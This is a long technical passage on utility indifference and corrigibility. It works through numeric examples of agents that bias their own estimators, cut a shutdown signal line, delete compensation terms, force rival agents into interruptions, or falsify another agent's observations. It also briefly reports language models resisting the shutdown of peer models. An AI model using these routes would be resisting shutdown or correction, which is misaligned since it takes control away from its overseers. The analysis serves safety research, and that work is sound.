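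The compensatory reward therefore depends on the agent's expectations as well as on what happens in the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the sum that the agent maximises, R′ + C, a pseudo-reward. An agent that can alter its expectations can alter the compensatory reward, a problem Armstrong described in a May 2016 forum post, *Double corrigibility better corrigibility*. If the agent foresees a change from u to v, it has a reason to replace its estimator E with E′, which assigns a high value to keeping u and a low value to moving to v. The agent would not make the estimator useless, since it will need E′ for later decisions, but it could bias it. The agent has this incentive only when a change is coming.

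*Example of double indifference*, a post from 2017, works through a case with a coin. The function u gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and v does the opposite. The agent starts with an estimator, E₀, that gives heads a probability of 1/2. Before the programmers replace u with v, the agent may switch to E₁, which gives heads a probability of 1. The coin is tossed after the replacement. If the agent keeps E₀, u and v each have an expected value of 1/2, so the compensatory reward C is 0 and the expected total is 1/2. Under E₁, u has an expected value of 1 and v has an expected value of 0, so switching makes C equal to 1. But the agent uses E₀ to decide whether to switch, and under E₀ the expected value of v is still 1/2, so the expected total from switching is 3/2. The agent therefore makes itself certain of heads, even though it currently considers heads and tails equally likely.

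An agent can gain by switching to a bad estimator even though it will go on to make bad decisions with it. To show this, the post adds a favourable bet on tails, which an agent with E₁ would turn down. If the bet has a stake of 0.2 and returns 1, for example, it raises the value of keeping E₀ by 0.3, to 0.8, but switching is still worth 1.5. The agent would leave its estimator alone only if the losses from bad decisions exceeded the extra compensation.

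In *Double indifference is better indifference*, Armstrong responds with a second payment, D, which the agent gets whenever it changes its estimator. D subtracts the compensation calculated with the new estimator and adds the compensation calculated with the current one. In the coin example, it subtracts 1 and adds 0, so switching is worth 0.5, the same as not switching. With the bet on offer, switching is worth 0.5 and keeping E₀ is worth 0.8, so the agent protects its estimator. D removes only the new estimator's effect on compensation, because some estimators are improvements and the agent should still want those.

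The second compensatory reward, D, creates a new opportunity for manipulation. An agent could adopt a bad estimator early on, knowing that it would change back before it had any real decision to make, and receive D for changing back. Each D must therefore also subtract all later D rewards. This definition is recursive but not circular, since each D depends only on later ones. The sum is finite if, for example, the utility functions are bounded and there are finitely many changes of both kinds.

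An agent doesn't need D if its estimators are sequentially unbiased, because ordinary compensation is then enough. *Double indifference is better indifference* uses this term for a series of estimators where the agent's present expectation of any later estimate equals its present estimate. The proof of Theorem 17 used the same property to cancel the two terms for R′. An agent that only updates on evidence by the rules of probability has this property, so the problem comes from rewriting the estimator, not from learning. Armstrong remarked in the discussion of the post that the estimator will in practice be an approximation of limited accuracy, so it could conceivably change.

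D would be hard to implement in such a system. Almost any action might affect the estimator indirectly, and the designers would have to recognise all these effects as changes that require compensation. The present estimator must also produce sensible estimates about itself and its possible successors. D removes only advantages that the present estimator can detect.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) also lists the manipulation of beliefs among the known faults of utility indifference, and proposes to avoid it by changing when the agent gets its reward. Hudson's agent has a discount factor of 0, so it maximizes only its next reward. That reward is the predicted long-run value of the chosen action under the original goal, assuming the agent rejects any update to its goal. The agent gets the same reward whether it accepts or rejects updates. Since the reward depends only on the choice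 of action and not on its results, the agent can receive it before acting. Later estimates don't affect the reward, so the agent gains nothing by arranging for them to be distorted.

### When nothing is at stake

Exact compensation leaves the agent with no reason to resist a change and none to go along with it, so any small consideration can determine which it does. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a series of simple cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) games, in which an AI system learns what a human values from the human's instructions. In one case in ten, a programming error has reversed a sign in the system's reward function, and in half of those cases the human loses 50 if the system follows its preferred course. The expected loss is therefore 2.5, while the human can never gain more than 2. If the human can reliably shut the system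 down, a cautious strategy yields 0.9 on average, but otherwise every strategy has a negative expected result.

Carey then applies a simple version of utility indifference. A system that shuts down gets the reward it would have expected from carrying on, as estimated once it has reached the state where the human can use the button. The system enters that state, and the button works, if avoiding it would slightly reduce the system's reward. But if avoiding it brings a slight gain, perhaps because the system can put the button's parts to other uses, the system stays away and the human can again expect to lose. The same happens with the sorting robot if cutting the signal line still reduces its reward by 0.5 but frees a motor worth 0.6. The robot then expects 10.1 from cutting the line and 10 from leaving it intact, so it cuts the line. This follows from Theorem 17, because before the change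 the robot does whatever is best by R, and taking the motor is best by R.

Designers might respond by raising the compensation to whatever the agent could get by avoiding the button, which is 10.1 here. Carey objects that the agent is then exactly indifferent, so its choice will often be undefined. Letting the human decide all ties does not help much, because shutting down is by construction always as good as the best alternative. The system would defer to the human in every state where shutdown was possible, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

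The objection holds for exact ties, but designers can break a tie without letting the human make every decision. Hudson adds a small bonus, δ, when the agent chooses to accept updates. The bonus depends on that choice and not on whether an update arrives, so it gives the agent no reason to provoke one. For the robot, working normally would be worth 10 if it rejects updates and 10 + δ if it accepts them, while cutting the line and accepting updates would be worth 9.5 + δ. The robot therefore works normally and accepts updates. This doesn't solve the problem of the motor. Hudson notes that the bonus gives the agent no strict reason to avoid an action that blocks updates without reducing its reward, so designers must ensure that disrupting the update channel does reduce it.

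The compensation itself has no margin of safety either. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the sum of R′ and C is unstable, because an agent that deleted C would neither gain nor lose expected reward. This is true of the robot if it deletes the payment along with the change. It expects 10 with the whole arrangement in place and 10 if it simply keeps R for good. (If it deleted only the payment and let the change go ahead, it would be 6 worse off.) They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of R′, so that

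C = V\*(R, h) − (1 − ε) · V(R′, π, h)

for some small ε. With ε = 0.01 the robot's compensation is 6.04 and its total is 10.04, so it would lose 0.04 by removing the arrangement. They expect that such an agent would probably still behave as Theorem 17 says. The robot certainly would not start preparing for R′, since an improvement of 4 would now bring it only 0.04.

With this repair, the robot would give up as much as 0.04 in reward to bring the change about. The repair also works only if R′ has a positive value. If R′ consisted mostly of fines and was worth −4, the total would be 9.96, and the robot would gain by deleting the arrangement. Designers could prevent this by adding a constant to R′, but they would need to know roughly how badly the agent might do. Armstrong had proposed a similar trade-off in 2015, suggesting that designers add a preference for learning new values to an indifferent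 agent. The agent would no longer be indifferent, but he thought designers could estimate the effect precisely, because they would be starting from indifference.

This balance is hardest to maintain in an agent that redesigns itself. Armstrong (2010) treats the adjustment as a filter, F, that turns a utility function u into an indifferent one, F(u). Applying F again changes nothing, because the two expected utilities are already equal. Every utility function that F leaves unchanged is indifferent to the event. Overseers could therefore confirm that an AI's new utility function was still indifferent by checking that F left it unchanged, without having to understand the function itself. Armstrong thought that if F sat in one place in the code and was easy to verify, the AI would find it hard to drop F without the overseers noticing.

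In 2010 Armstrong thought it evident that an AI with an indifferent utility function would replace it only with another indifferent one, unless something made F a disadvantage in itself. His example was another agent that had sworn to blow up any AI with such a function. He added that this was not automatically true. The later remark about deleting C gives a reason for doubt, because if the agent loses nothing by removing the adjustment, a much more ordinary disadvantage could be enough. For example, computing the long-run value of two reward functions takes time, and a self-improving agent might remove the calculation just to save time.

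Keeping F may not be enough, either. The filter changes utilities only in worlds where the chosen event could happen. Armstrong warned that an AI could keep F intact and raise the utility of defecting in other worlds, such as those where nobody ever sets off the process on the wire. The new function would pass the overseers' check, even though it gave the AI more reason to betray them before they tried to press the button.

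## Repeated changes and several agents: how the compensations add up

Programmers who correct a reward function once will probably have to correct it again. Theorem 17 covers only one change at one step, so it gives no guarantee for an agent that expects a third reward function after the second. *Indifference* (Armstrong, 2019) extends the compensatory reward to a possible change at every step, and then to groups of agents that can affect each other's changes. Armstrong developed the formalism with Henrik Åslund.

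### A reward function for every step

At each step t the agent makes an observation, which completes the history hₜ, and then acts. Every observation includes the settings of certain switches, such as levers, buttons or bits in a memory. Together, these settings determine Rₜ, the reward function the agent should have at step t. The agent therefore always knows Rₜ, but it may not know how the switches will be set at the next step, and its own actions may affect them.

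Armstrong calls an agent indifferent if it acts at every step as if Rₜ would stay in force for ever. The task is then to find rewards that make this the best way to act. What happens at step t + 1 earns the agent Rₜ(hₜ₊₁), even if the switches have moved in the meantime, because Rₜ was in force when the agent chose its action. If the new function scored the result instead, the agent would start working for that function one step early. On top of this reward comes a compensation for any move of the switches:

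C(hₜ₊₁) = V\*(Rₜ, hₜ₊₁) − V\*(Rₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁)

As before, V\*(R, h) is the most that the agent could expect by R after history h. Both values assume that the function in question never changes again. They count the reward of the following step in full and discount only the later ones. The payment arrives one step before those rewards begin, so Armstrong multiplies it by γ, and at step t + 1 the agent receives

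Rₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γC(hₜ₊₁)

If the switches have not moved, the two values are equal and C is 0. Both are the best values the agent could achieve, whereas Theorem 17 subtracts the value it will actually get under the new function. The extension therefore assumes that the agent acts optimally under every function it may come to have.

### Why the new value cancels

Suppose for the moment that everything the agent receives after step t + 1 is worth V\*(Rₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁), the value its new function would have with no further changes. Seen from step t, an action brings in the reward and the payment of the next step, followed by that remainder, discounted once. The agent expects

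E[Rₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γV\*(Rₜ, hₜ₊₁) − γV\*(Rₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁) + γV\*(Rₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁)]

The value of the new function appears twice with opposite signs, which leaves

E[Rₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γV\*(Rₜ, hₜ₊₁)]

An agent that was going to keep Rₜ forever would maximise the same expression, by the Bellman equation, which splits a long-run value into the next reward and the discounted value of what follows. Both agents therefore choose the same action, and the total is V\*(Rₜ, hₜ) for both. So if the supposition holds at one step, it also holds at the step before.

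Armstrong proves the result for episodes with a fixed last step and γ = 1. After the last step every value is 0, so the supposition is true there, and the argument carries it back to the beginning. He also states the result for endless runs with γ below 1, but does not prove it. The following argument, which is not in his post, fills the gap. If we cut the run off after T steps and credit the agent with V\*(R_T, h_T) in place of everything it would receive later, the calculation above is exact for the shortened run. An agent that always acts on its current function gets V\*(R₀, h₀), and no other way of acting gets more. Measured from the start, both the credited amount and the later amount it replaces are multiplied by γᵀ. If rewards are bounded, the values and payments are too, and the discounted difference between the two amounts goes to 0 as T grows.

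This argument holds however many changes there are, however likely they are, and whether or not the agent can influence them. The payments also simplify planning, because they let the agent plan for one function at a time. Without them, the best thing to do under R depends on what the agent will do under R′, which depends on what it would do under the function after that. Hudson therefore defines the best policies for all possible goals together, as an equilibrium in which each policy takes the others into account.

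But the cancellation applies only to differences between two functions at the same history, so the agent can still prefer one history to another. If moving the switch also disabled the sorting robot for ten steps, the value of R itself would fall from 10 to about 3.5, and the robot would still have a reason to prevent the move.

### Two changes for the sorting robot

The sorting robot earns 1 per step under R and 0.4 under R′, with γ = 0.9. Suppose the designers replace R with R′ at the first step, and at the second step replace R′ with R″, which gives 0.7 per step. If each function lasted forever, R, R′ and R″ would be worth 10, 4 and 7. The compensations are therefore 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 − 7 = −3.

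| Step | Reward | γC | Sum, discounted to the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (by R) | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 (by R′) | −2.7 | −2.07 |
| 3 and later | 0.7 per step (by R″), worth 7 | 0 | 5.67 |

Written out in full, the total is

1 + 5.4 + 0.36 − 2.43 + 5.67 = 10

This is what the robot would have earned by keeping R. The first payment was calculated to bring the total to 10 if R′ lasted, since 1 + 5.4 + 3.6 = 10. But the second change replaces a future worth 4 with one worth 7, so the second payment removes the extra 3.

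If both changes came at the same moment, the compensations would add up to 6 − 3 = 3, which is the difference between 10 and 7 and doesn't depend on R′. When time passes between the changes, the designers can't add the compensations in this way. A single compensation of 3 at the first change would bring the total to 1 + 2.7 + 0.36 + 5.67 = 9.73. The deduction for R″ would come one step early and lower the total by 2.7 instead of 2.43, so the robot would give up as much as 0.27 in reward to keep R. With ten steps under R′ instead of one, the shortfall would be about 1.76.

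Adjusting the first payment for an expected second change is also a mistake. A robot that foresees R″ expects 0.4 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.7 after the first change, so the designers might set the first payment at only 10 − 6.7 = 3.3. If they also make the second payment, they deduct the gain from R″ twice, and the total falls to 7.57. If they drop the second payment, the total is 10 again, but only as seen from the start. After the first payment, the robot gets 6.7 if the second change happens and 4 if it doesn't, so it would give up as much as 2.7 to make sure that it happens. Each payment must therefore be calculated as if the new function were permanent, even when another change is expected.

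Leaving out a compensation restores the robot's incentive to resist or cause changes. Without the compensation of 6, the total is 4.6, and the robot resists the first change. Without the deduction of 3, the total is 12.43, and the robot has a reason to bring about both changes, because it can't reach the second without the first. An error in a late compensation can affect what the agent does long before that compensation is applied.

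The deductions are needed, even though they look like penalties for accepting a correction, because without them the robot could gain from repeated switches. Suppose the designers gave the robot 6 whenever R′ replaced R and deducted nothing when R returned. If the robot could get them to switch at every step, the endless alternation would be worth about 35.6, compared with 10 for R undisturbed. With a deduction of 6 at each return, the alternation is worth exactly 10.

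Frequent changes can still cause harm even when the compensations are correct. The robot does not plan for the next change, so it may begin a long job under each reward function and finish none of them.

### Two racing cars

With several agents, the switches select a reward function for each of them, and every agent sees all the switches and everyone's actions. Each agent's compensation is still an old value minus a new one, measured by that agent's own rewards. The old value is what the agent would expect if all the agents acted optimally for the old set of reward functions, and the new value is what it would expect if they all acted optimally for the new set. An agent can therefore gain or lose reward through compensation because another agent's reward function has changed.

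Armstrong shows why this is necessary with an example of two self-driving cars that will race on a tropical track but train on a cold one, where ice sometimes forms. When a car skids, its controller takes over and brakes it remotely. The controllers don't want the cars to learn to avoid ice, because that skill would slow them down in the tropics. They therefore make each car indifferent to its own interruption, using the kind of compensation described for a single agent.

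Car 2 eventually learns to force Car 1 onto the ice, where the controller brakes Car 1 and Car 2 wins. Car 1 has no reason to keep off the ice, since the compensatory reward offsets its loss, and in time it learns to do the same to Car 2. Each car is indifferent to its own interruption, as its designers intended, but gains when the other is interrupted.

A win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and Car 1 has a 60% chance of winning if nobody interferes. While the controller is braking a car, the switches replace that car's reward function with one that gives 0 for everything. Armstrong leaves discounting out of the example.

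| | Car 1 expects | Car 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Car 1 on the ice, payment to Car 1 only | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 1 |
| Car 1 on the ice, payments to both cars | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

In the last row, Car 2 loses 0.6 although its own reward function has not changed. The deduction equals what Car 2 gains when Car 1 is interrupted, so Car 2 has no reason to cause an interruption. It also has no reason to prevent one, which matters if Car 1 starts to skid on its own.

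These figures assume that the ice itself doesn't change the cars' chances. The old values in the payments are the cars' chances from their current position, with Car 1 already on the ice, if nobody braked it. Armstrong takes these to be 0.6 and 0.4, as they were before. But ice can slow a car even when its controller isn't braking, and the payments remove only the advantage that comes from the interruption. If Car 1 had only a 30% chance from there with its brakes off, the payment to Car 2 would be 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and forcing Car 1 onto the ice would be worth 0.7 to Car 2, compared with 0.4 for racing fairly. Car 1 would expect only 0.3 and would learn to avoid ice after all.

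Potter and colleagues found that language models sometimes resist the shutdown of other models (Fortune, 2026). The replication *Peer preservation in LLMs* found no significant difference when the peer was a human employee facing dismissal, so the behaviour is not specific to AI shutdown.

### What the designers have to know about the other agents

In the comments under Armstrong's post, David Manheim asked how anyone would notice such an interaction in a less obvious case. He saw the ice tactic as an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good guide once people or machines optimise for it. Armstrong disagreed, replying that ordinary indifference does exactly what it was designed to do, and that indifference to other agents' interruptions must be designed separately. This answers the point about Goodhart's law but not the question of how to notice the interaction. Engineers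 who had not thought of the ice tactic would have had no reason to compensate Car 2 when somebody braked Car 1.

Manheim agreed that the design was a step in the right direction and listed the assumptions behind it. Armstrong did not reply in the thread, but the post is relevant to several of these assumptions.

With several agents, the payments seem to need a single best outcome for the group. Suppose two robots meet repeatedly in a corridor, and each earns 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to always keep left, meaning that neither can gain by changing its own policy alone. It is also an equilibrium for both to always keep right, or for each to pick a side at random, though they then earn only 0.5 on average. The old value in the payment could therefore be 1 or 0.5. If the designers use 1 but the robots would have kept choosing at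 random, each robot gains 0.5 from the change.

Armstrong allows any notion of optimality, including Nash equilibrium, as long as every agent can compute its policy and can't do better by departing from it. He also needs agents to act the same way whenever they face the same expected rewards, whether these come from plain reward functions or from rewards with payments added. He calls this a lemma, but for a group it is a condition on the notion of optimality. A rule for choosing among equilibria could satisfy it, but everyone who designs an agent for the group would then have to use the same rule.

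Manheim also objected that the designers must know a great deal about every agent, but the construction requires less knowledge than it seems to. Armstrong allows each agent its own observations and probabilities, and lets it estimate what the others will do. As with the single robot, the compensation only has to match the agent's own expectations. If Car 2 puts its chance of winning at 0.5 when it is really 0.4, and expects to win for certain once Car 1 is braked, a deduction of 0.5 leaves it indifferent, though its bad estimate may still lead it to drive badly.

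An agent that is unsure how the switches are set can maximise the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how probable it thinks each setting is. A sorting robot that thought the switch was 70% likely to be set to blue parcels and 30% likely to be set to red would then earn 0.7 for a blue parcel and 0.3 for a red one. New evidence about the switch would change these numbers and would presumably require compensation, just as a press does, but Armstrong does not define any for this case.

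Manheim was unsure whether the compensations could be calculated at all, since an agent's best policy may change with the compensations themselves. The construction seems to avoid this problem, because the values in C come from policies that are optimal for the plain reward functions, without any compensations, so the designers can work these values out first. Predicting those policies is still difficult, because the designers have to say how each of the other agents would have acted with a reward function that it no longer has. Manheim called this a critical issue that he was still trying to understand, and Armstrong acknowledges that his notation for expected values leaves a whole theory of such counterfactuals implicit.

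Adding new agents creates a more practical difficulty. Suppose a third car joins, and the chances of winning become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the controller brakes Car 1, they become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The right payment to Car 2 is now −0.3. If the designers keep the old deduction of 0.6, Car 2 expects 0 when Car 1 is on the ice and 0.3 otherwise, so it has a reason to prevent the interruption. Car 3, which receives no payments, can double its chance of winning by forcing Car 1 onto the ice. The designers could recalculate all the payments when Car 3 arrives, but only if they know it has arrived and what it is trying to do.

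Manheim added that anyone who can compute another agent's reward function could plausibly use that knowledge to hijack the agent, so rival racing teams would have good reason to keep their reward functions secret. They would also have little reason to accept the deductions, since the deduction from Car 2's reward protects the other team's ability to brake its own car. The scheme fits best where one organisation runs all the agents.

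### Learning from other agents' interruptions

The racing cars resemble an earlier pair in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017). In that paper's example, Adam and Bob ride in self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars earn rewards for speed and lose a little for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, who is ahead, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow closely despite the small penalty, because this keeps both cars moving. When snow falls and Adam needs to brake, his car would still obey him, but he doesn't dare brake because Bob's car has learned to stay so close.

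In this example the agents learn by trial and error and receive no compensation. El Mhamdi and colleagues mostly consider Q-learners. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates of the discounted reward that follows each action in each state, and it updates one entry after every step. The researchers define dynamic safe interruptibility for a group of such learners by two conditions. First, interruptions must not stop the agents from trying every action in every state infinitely often. Second, given the current tables, the state and the action, the probabilities for the next update must not depend on how often the agents are subject to interruption.

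The first condition means the agents can't obey every interruption from the start. El Mhamdi and colleagues let the probability of obedience rise gradually towards 1. Under one of their schedules, the chance of ignoring an interruption after t steps is proportional to 1/log t. With the largest constant they allow, an agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. They chose the schedule for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and expect that faster schedules would be enough in practice.

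Whether the second condition holds depends on what each agent can observe. Take two agents, a and b, that each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if their choices match. An interruption forces a to choose 0 and b to choose 1. Suppose b's table favours 1, so b chooses 0 only when exploring at random. If b explores in a fifth of its free steps, it chooses 0 in a tenth of them, so a's choice of 0 earns a reward one time in ten. If interruptions control b nine times in ten, that rate falls to one in a hundred. Agent a observes only its own choices and rewards, so it lowers its estimate for 0 because of interruptions to b that it can't observe. El Mhamdi and colleagues use this game to prove that independent Q-learners, which record only their own actions, do not meet the second condition.

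Agents that record everyone's actions do meet it. In their tables, the entry for "both choose 0" always receives a reward of 1, no matter how rarely that happens or why b chose 0. But each agent has to observe all the others, and the tables grow quickly. With ten agents and five actions each, every table needs almost ten million entries per state.

The less demanding remedy is a signal at the end of each step that tells every agent whether any of them was interrupted. If one was, they all discard the step. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners then meet both conditions. Bob's car would never learn from a step in which Adam braked, so it would not find out that following closely prevents braking.

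Discarding interrupted steps is safe only if interruptions don't depend on how a step turns out. If operators interrupted agents only when the agents reached one particular state, the agents would discard every record of reaching it and conclude that it is never reached. The researchers rule this out by having operators decide whether to interrupt before the agents act.

Even when both conditions hold, they protect only what the agents learn from each step. Interruptions can still make some situations more common than others and so steer the group towards a different equilibrium. An agent that chooses its actions by predicting what the others will do may also take their interruptions into account, even though its table does not reflect them. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest extending the definition to everything a policy depends on. They left neural networks for later work, noting that a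 network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into.

Neither the signal nor Armstrong's payments work if an agent can deceive another about the switches. If Car 2 could make Car 1 observe that its brakes were on, Car 1 would stop racing. The real switches would not have moved, so Car 2 would win without a deduction. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) studies an adversary that falsifies what an agent sees. In its example, operators can interrupt the agent in only one state, and the adversary makes a dangerous state look like that one. An agent that always takes the action it thinks best repeats its mistake in the dangerous state and never leaves it.

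Their remedy is to have the agent sometimes choose actions at random, excluding ones such as driving off a cliff, so that it has some chance of reaching a place where an operator can step in. The drawback is that it never fully settles on the best policy. They also point out that an adversary can influence the operator, for example by changing the music in the car so that the driver is less inclined to brake.

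### Groups of agents without payments

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, replace compensation with uncertainty. They start from the off-switch game, in which an agent wants what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to the human. Acting without asking and doing nothing are both worth 0 on average. If the agent instead defers to a human who judges the action correctly with probability p, the expected value is p − 0.5, which is 0.5 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses at random. Unlike an indifferent agent, this agent has a reason to accept correction, as long as it is uncertain and considers the human's judgment reliable enough.

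In a game with two agents, each can choose one of two actions or ask the human to choose for it. Dable-Heath and colleagues call the game corrigible if both agents ask in its only Nash equilibrium. When each agent has a best action whatever the other does, the agents are more willing to ask a more reliable human. But when the agents think they may be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where the best action depends on the other's choice, an agent with certain beliefs asks more often as the human becomes less reliable.

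They also study a defender, such as software guarding a computer network, that can ask a human for help against an adversary. If the human is perfectly reliable, the defender asks whenever it has any real uncertainty about the payoffs, however many adversaries there are. If the human is fallible, they expect asking to become less attractive as the groups and lists of actions grow, because each instruction then carries less information. They leave open whether agents that keep learning could come to hold beliefs under which they no longer ask.

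In the two-agent version they analyse, the human follows a fixed strategy and corrects an agent only if that agent has asked. One agent can't provoke the human into interrupting the other, so the model has nothing like the ice tactic. The model shows when each agent will accept correction of itself, and ordinary indifference also achieves that acceptance.

Hudson's transformation handles repeated changes without adding up payments. For each action, his agent receives a single number, the predicted value, which is essentially what remains after the cancellation in Armstrong's sum. Armstrong's agent arrives at this quantity through rewards and payments spread over the whole future. Hudson's agent gives later steps no weight, so a mistake at a later change gives it no reason to seek or avoid the earlier ones. Hudson criticises a cancelling term that Koen Holtman proposed in 2020 for restricting,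 much as safe interruptibility does, what the description of the world may include about the agent and its shutdown signals.

The racing cars would still have a problem, because Hudson designed the transformation to preserve the agent's choice of actions under its original goal and change only its response to updates. If Car 2's goal were to win, it would accept every correction from its own controller but keep forcing Car 1 onto the ice. To prevent this, its original goal would have to include some concern for Car 1's brakes.

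Hudson does address new agents that an existing agent creates. He calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and gives the agent a reason to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible. He modifies the transformation so that agents pass it on to the agents they create. A third car that somebody else brought to the track would still have whatever goal its makers gave it.

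## When the sums stay finite, and what the discount rate does

A compensatory reward is one value minus another, so designers can calculate it only if both values are finite. Armstrong's 2015 rule for replacing u with v therefore requires bounded utility functions or, failing that, an agent that can produce only a bounded amount of utility. For repeated changes, Armstrong in 2019 required the expected reward to be defined and finite for every reward function, every history and every set of policies. He noted that this holds when the number of turns is finite, or when rewards are bounded and the discount factor γ is below 1.

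*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) proves the endless case for a single agent by taking a run of n steps and letting n grow without limit. This works only if the values converge. If no reward exceeds B in absolute value, looking one step further ahead changes a value by at most γⁿB, which shrinks to zero as n grows when γ is below 1.

Holtman calls the bound B the easiest way to keep the sums finite. Rewards can also grow over time, as long as discounting shrinks them faster. At γ = 0.9, a reward that starts at 1 and grows by 10% per step has a discounted sum of 100, because each term is 0.99 times the one before. If the reward grows by 12% per step, each term is 1.008 times the one before and the sum is infinite.

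Armstrong's weaker condition is that the agent can produce only bounded utility, even if its utility function is unbounded. For example, a count of sorted parcels has no upper limit, but a machine in a warehouse that will only ever receive a million parcels cannot sort more than a million. However, the compensatory reward depends on the agent's own expectations, so the agent has to believe in the limit too. If the machine assigns any nonzero probability to an endless supply of parcels that it could sort, its expected count is infinite.

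Even with a finite number of turns, the expected reward can be infinite. Suppose R′ gives 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected reward, so a single step has an infinite expected reward although every reward the agent could get is finite. This can't happen if rewards are bounded.

The bound has to cover the current reward function and any that might replace it. Holtman points out that an agent without compensation would have a reason to manipulate people into installing a function with larger or even infinite rewards. Compensation normally removes this reason, but it cannot subtract an infinite value and leave a definite result. Designers would therefore do well to have the input channel reject any function whose rewards fall outside the agreed range.

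### What goes wrong with infinite values

If the sorting robot, which earns 1 per step under R and 0.4 under R′, runs forever with γ = 1, both values are infinite and their difference is undefined. Subtracting the rewards step by step leaves 0.6 each time, which suggests infinite compensation. Matching every two steps under R with five under R′ leaves 2 − 2 = 0, which suggests no compensation. Matching every one step with three leaves 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which suggests an infinite deduction. The definition of C provides no basis for choosing among these results.

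Suppose instead that only the old value is infinite. Then C is infinite too, and so is the agent's expected total after any action that leaves some chance of the change. The agent has no reason to prefer an action that sacrifices little reward to one that sacrifices more, since infinity minus 0.5 is still infinity. If only the new value is infinite, the agent receives an infinite deduction at once, but the rewards meant to offset it arrive one finite amount at a time, so its running total stays at minus infinity.

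With γ = 1, the sums can fail to converge even when every value is finite, if the changes never stop. Suppose R gives a single reward of 1 for delivering a parcel, and R′ always gives 0. A delivery takes two steps in a row under R, but the designers switch between R and R′ at every step, so the robot never delivers anything. Each change from R to R′ adds a compensating reward of 1, and each change back subtracts 1, so the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

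At every point in this run, the total so far plus the value of the current function is 1, as the cancellation requires. But half the time, that 1 comes entirely from a delivery the robot has not yet made. A discount factor below 1 would gradually shrink the weight of this uncollected value towards zero, whereas γ = 1 leaves it at full weight for ever.

### How large the payments can be

Armstrong sets no limit on the size of the payments, but limits follow from his definitions. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let the run be endless. No value can then exceed

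1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

or fall below 0. C is the difference between two such values, so its size is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

The expected total has the same upper limit however often the reward function changes, because an optimal agent's expected total equals the value of its first reward function.

The payments themselves can add up to much more. Each one is γC, so its size is at most γ/(1 − γ). If there is a change at every step, the discounted sizes, ignoring plus and minus signs, can add up to

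γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = γ/(1 − γ)²

This is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99.

Switching back and forth between two reward functions reaches the limit. Suppose R gives 1 per step, the other function always gives 0, and the designers switch at every step. At γ = 0.9, the two functions are worth 10 and 0, so C alternates between 10 and −10.

| Step | Reward | γC | Sum, discounted to the first step | Running total |
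|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | −9 | −8.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | −9 | −6.56 | 3.44 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 6.56 | 10 |

The agent earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …, or about 5.26. The payments come to 9 − 8.1 + 7.29 − …, or about 4.74, for a total of 10. The 4.74 is the difference between payments of about 47.4 and deductions of about 42.6. The running total swings widely at first because R applies again after each even step, when the agent has already lost the value of rewards it has yet to earn.

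This example is deterministic. When outcomes are random, the total an agent actually receives can lie far outside the range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), because that range limits only the average over all possible runs. The largest possible rewards plus the largest possible payments give an upper limit of 1/(1 − γ)², and the largest deductions with no rewards give a lower limit of −γ/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9 these limits are 100 and −90. Only very improbable runs come near them, but an unlucky run can easily end below zero.

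Suppose, for instance, that every reward function needs its own machine. One new machine in ten turns out to be broken at its first step and never earns anything, while the others earn 1 per step for ever. A function whose machine nobody has tried yet is therefore worth 9. Whenever a machine proves broken, the designers replace the reward function with another, and the robot pays 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for the change. If the first two machines are broken and the third works, the robot receives

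−8.1 − 7.29 + 8.1 = −7.29

although none of the reward functions ever gives a negative reward. This happens in 0.9% of runs. The average over all runs is still 9, so a robot that maximises its expected total has no reason to mind.

However, software that caps extreme rewards would break the agent's indifference. The sorting robot needs compensation of 6 at γ = 0.9 and 60 at γ = 0.99, so a cap of 5 would leave it 1 short in the first case and 55 short in the second. Designers could avoid large one-time rewards by spreading the compensation out, since a single reward of C is worth the same as (1 − γ)C at every step from then on. With rewards between 0 and 1, the amount per step is never larger than 1. For the sorting robot it is 0.6 whatever γ is, which raises the 0.4 it receives under R′ back to 1. But the robot then has a reason to protect future compensation or escape future deductions,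 for example by ending the run if that would stop the deductions.

### Higher discount factors and small errors

A discount factor closer to 1 gives more weight to the distant future, so a steady difference between two reward functions adds up to a larger total. The sorting robot loses 0.6 per step when R′ replaces R, so its compensation is 0.6/(1 − γ), which is 6 at γ = 0.9, 60 at 0.99 and 600 at 0.999.

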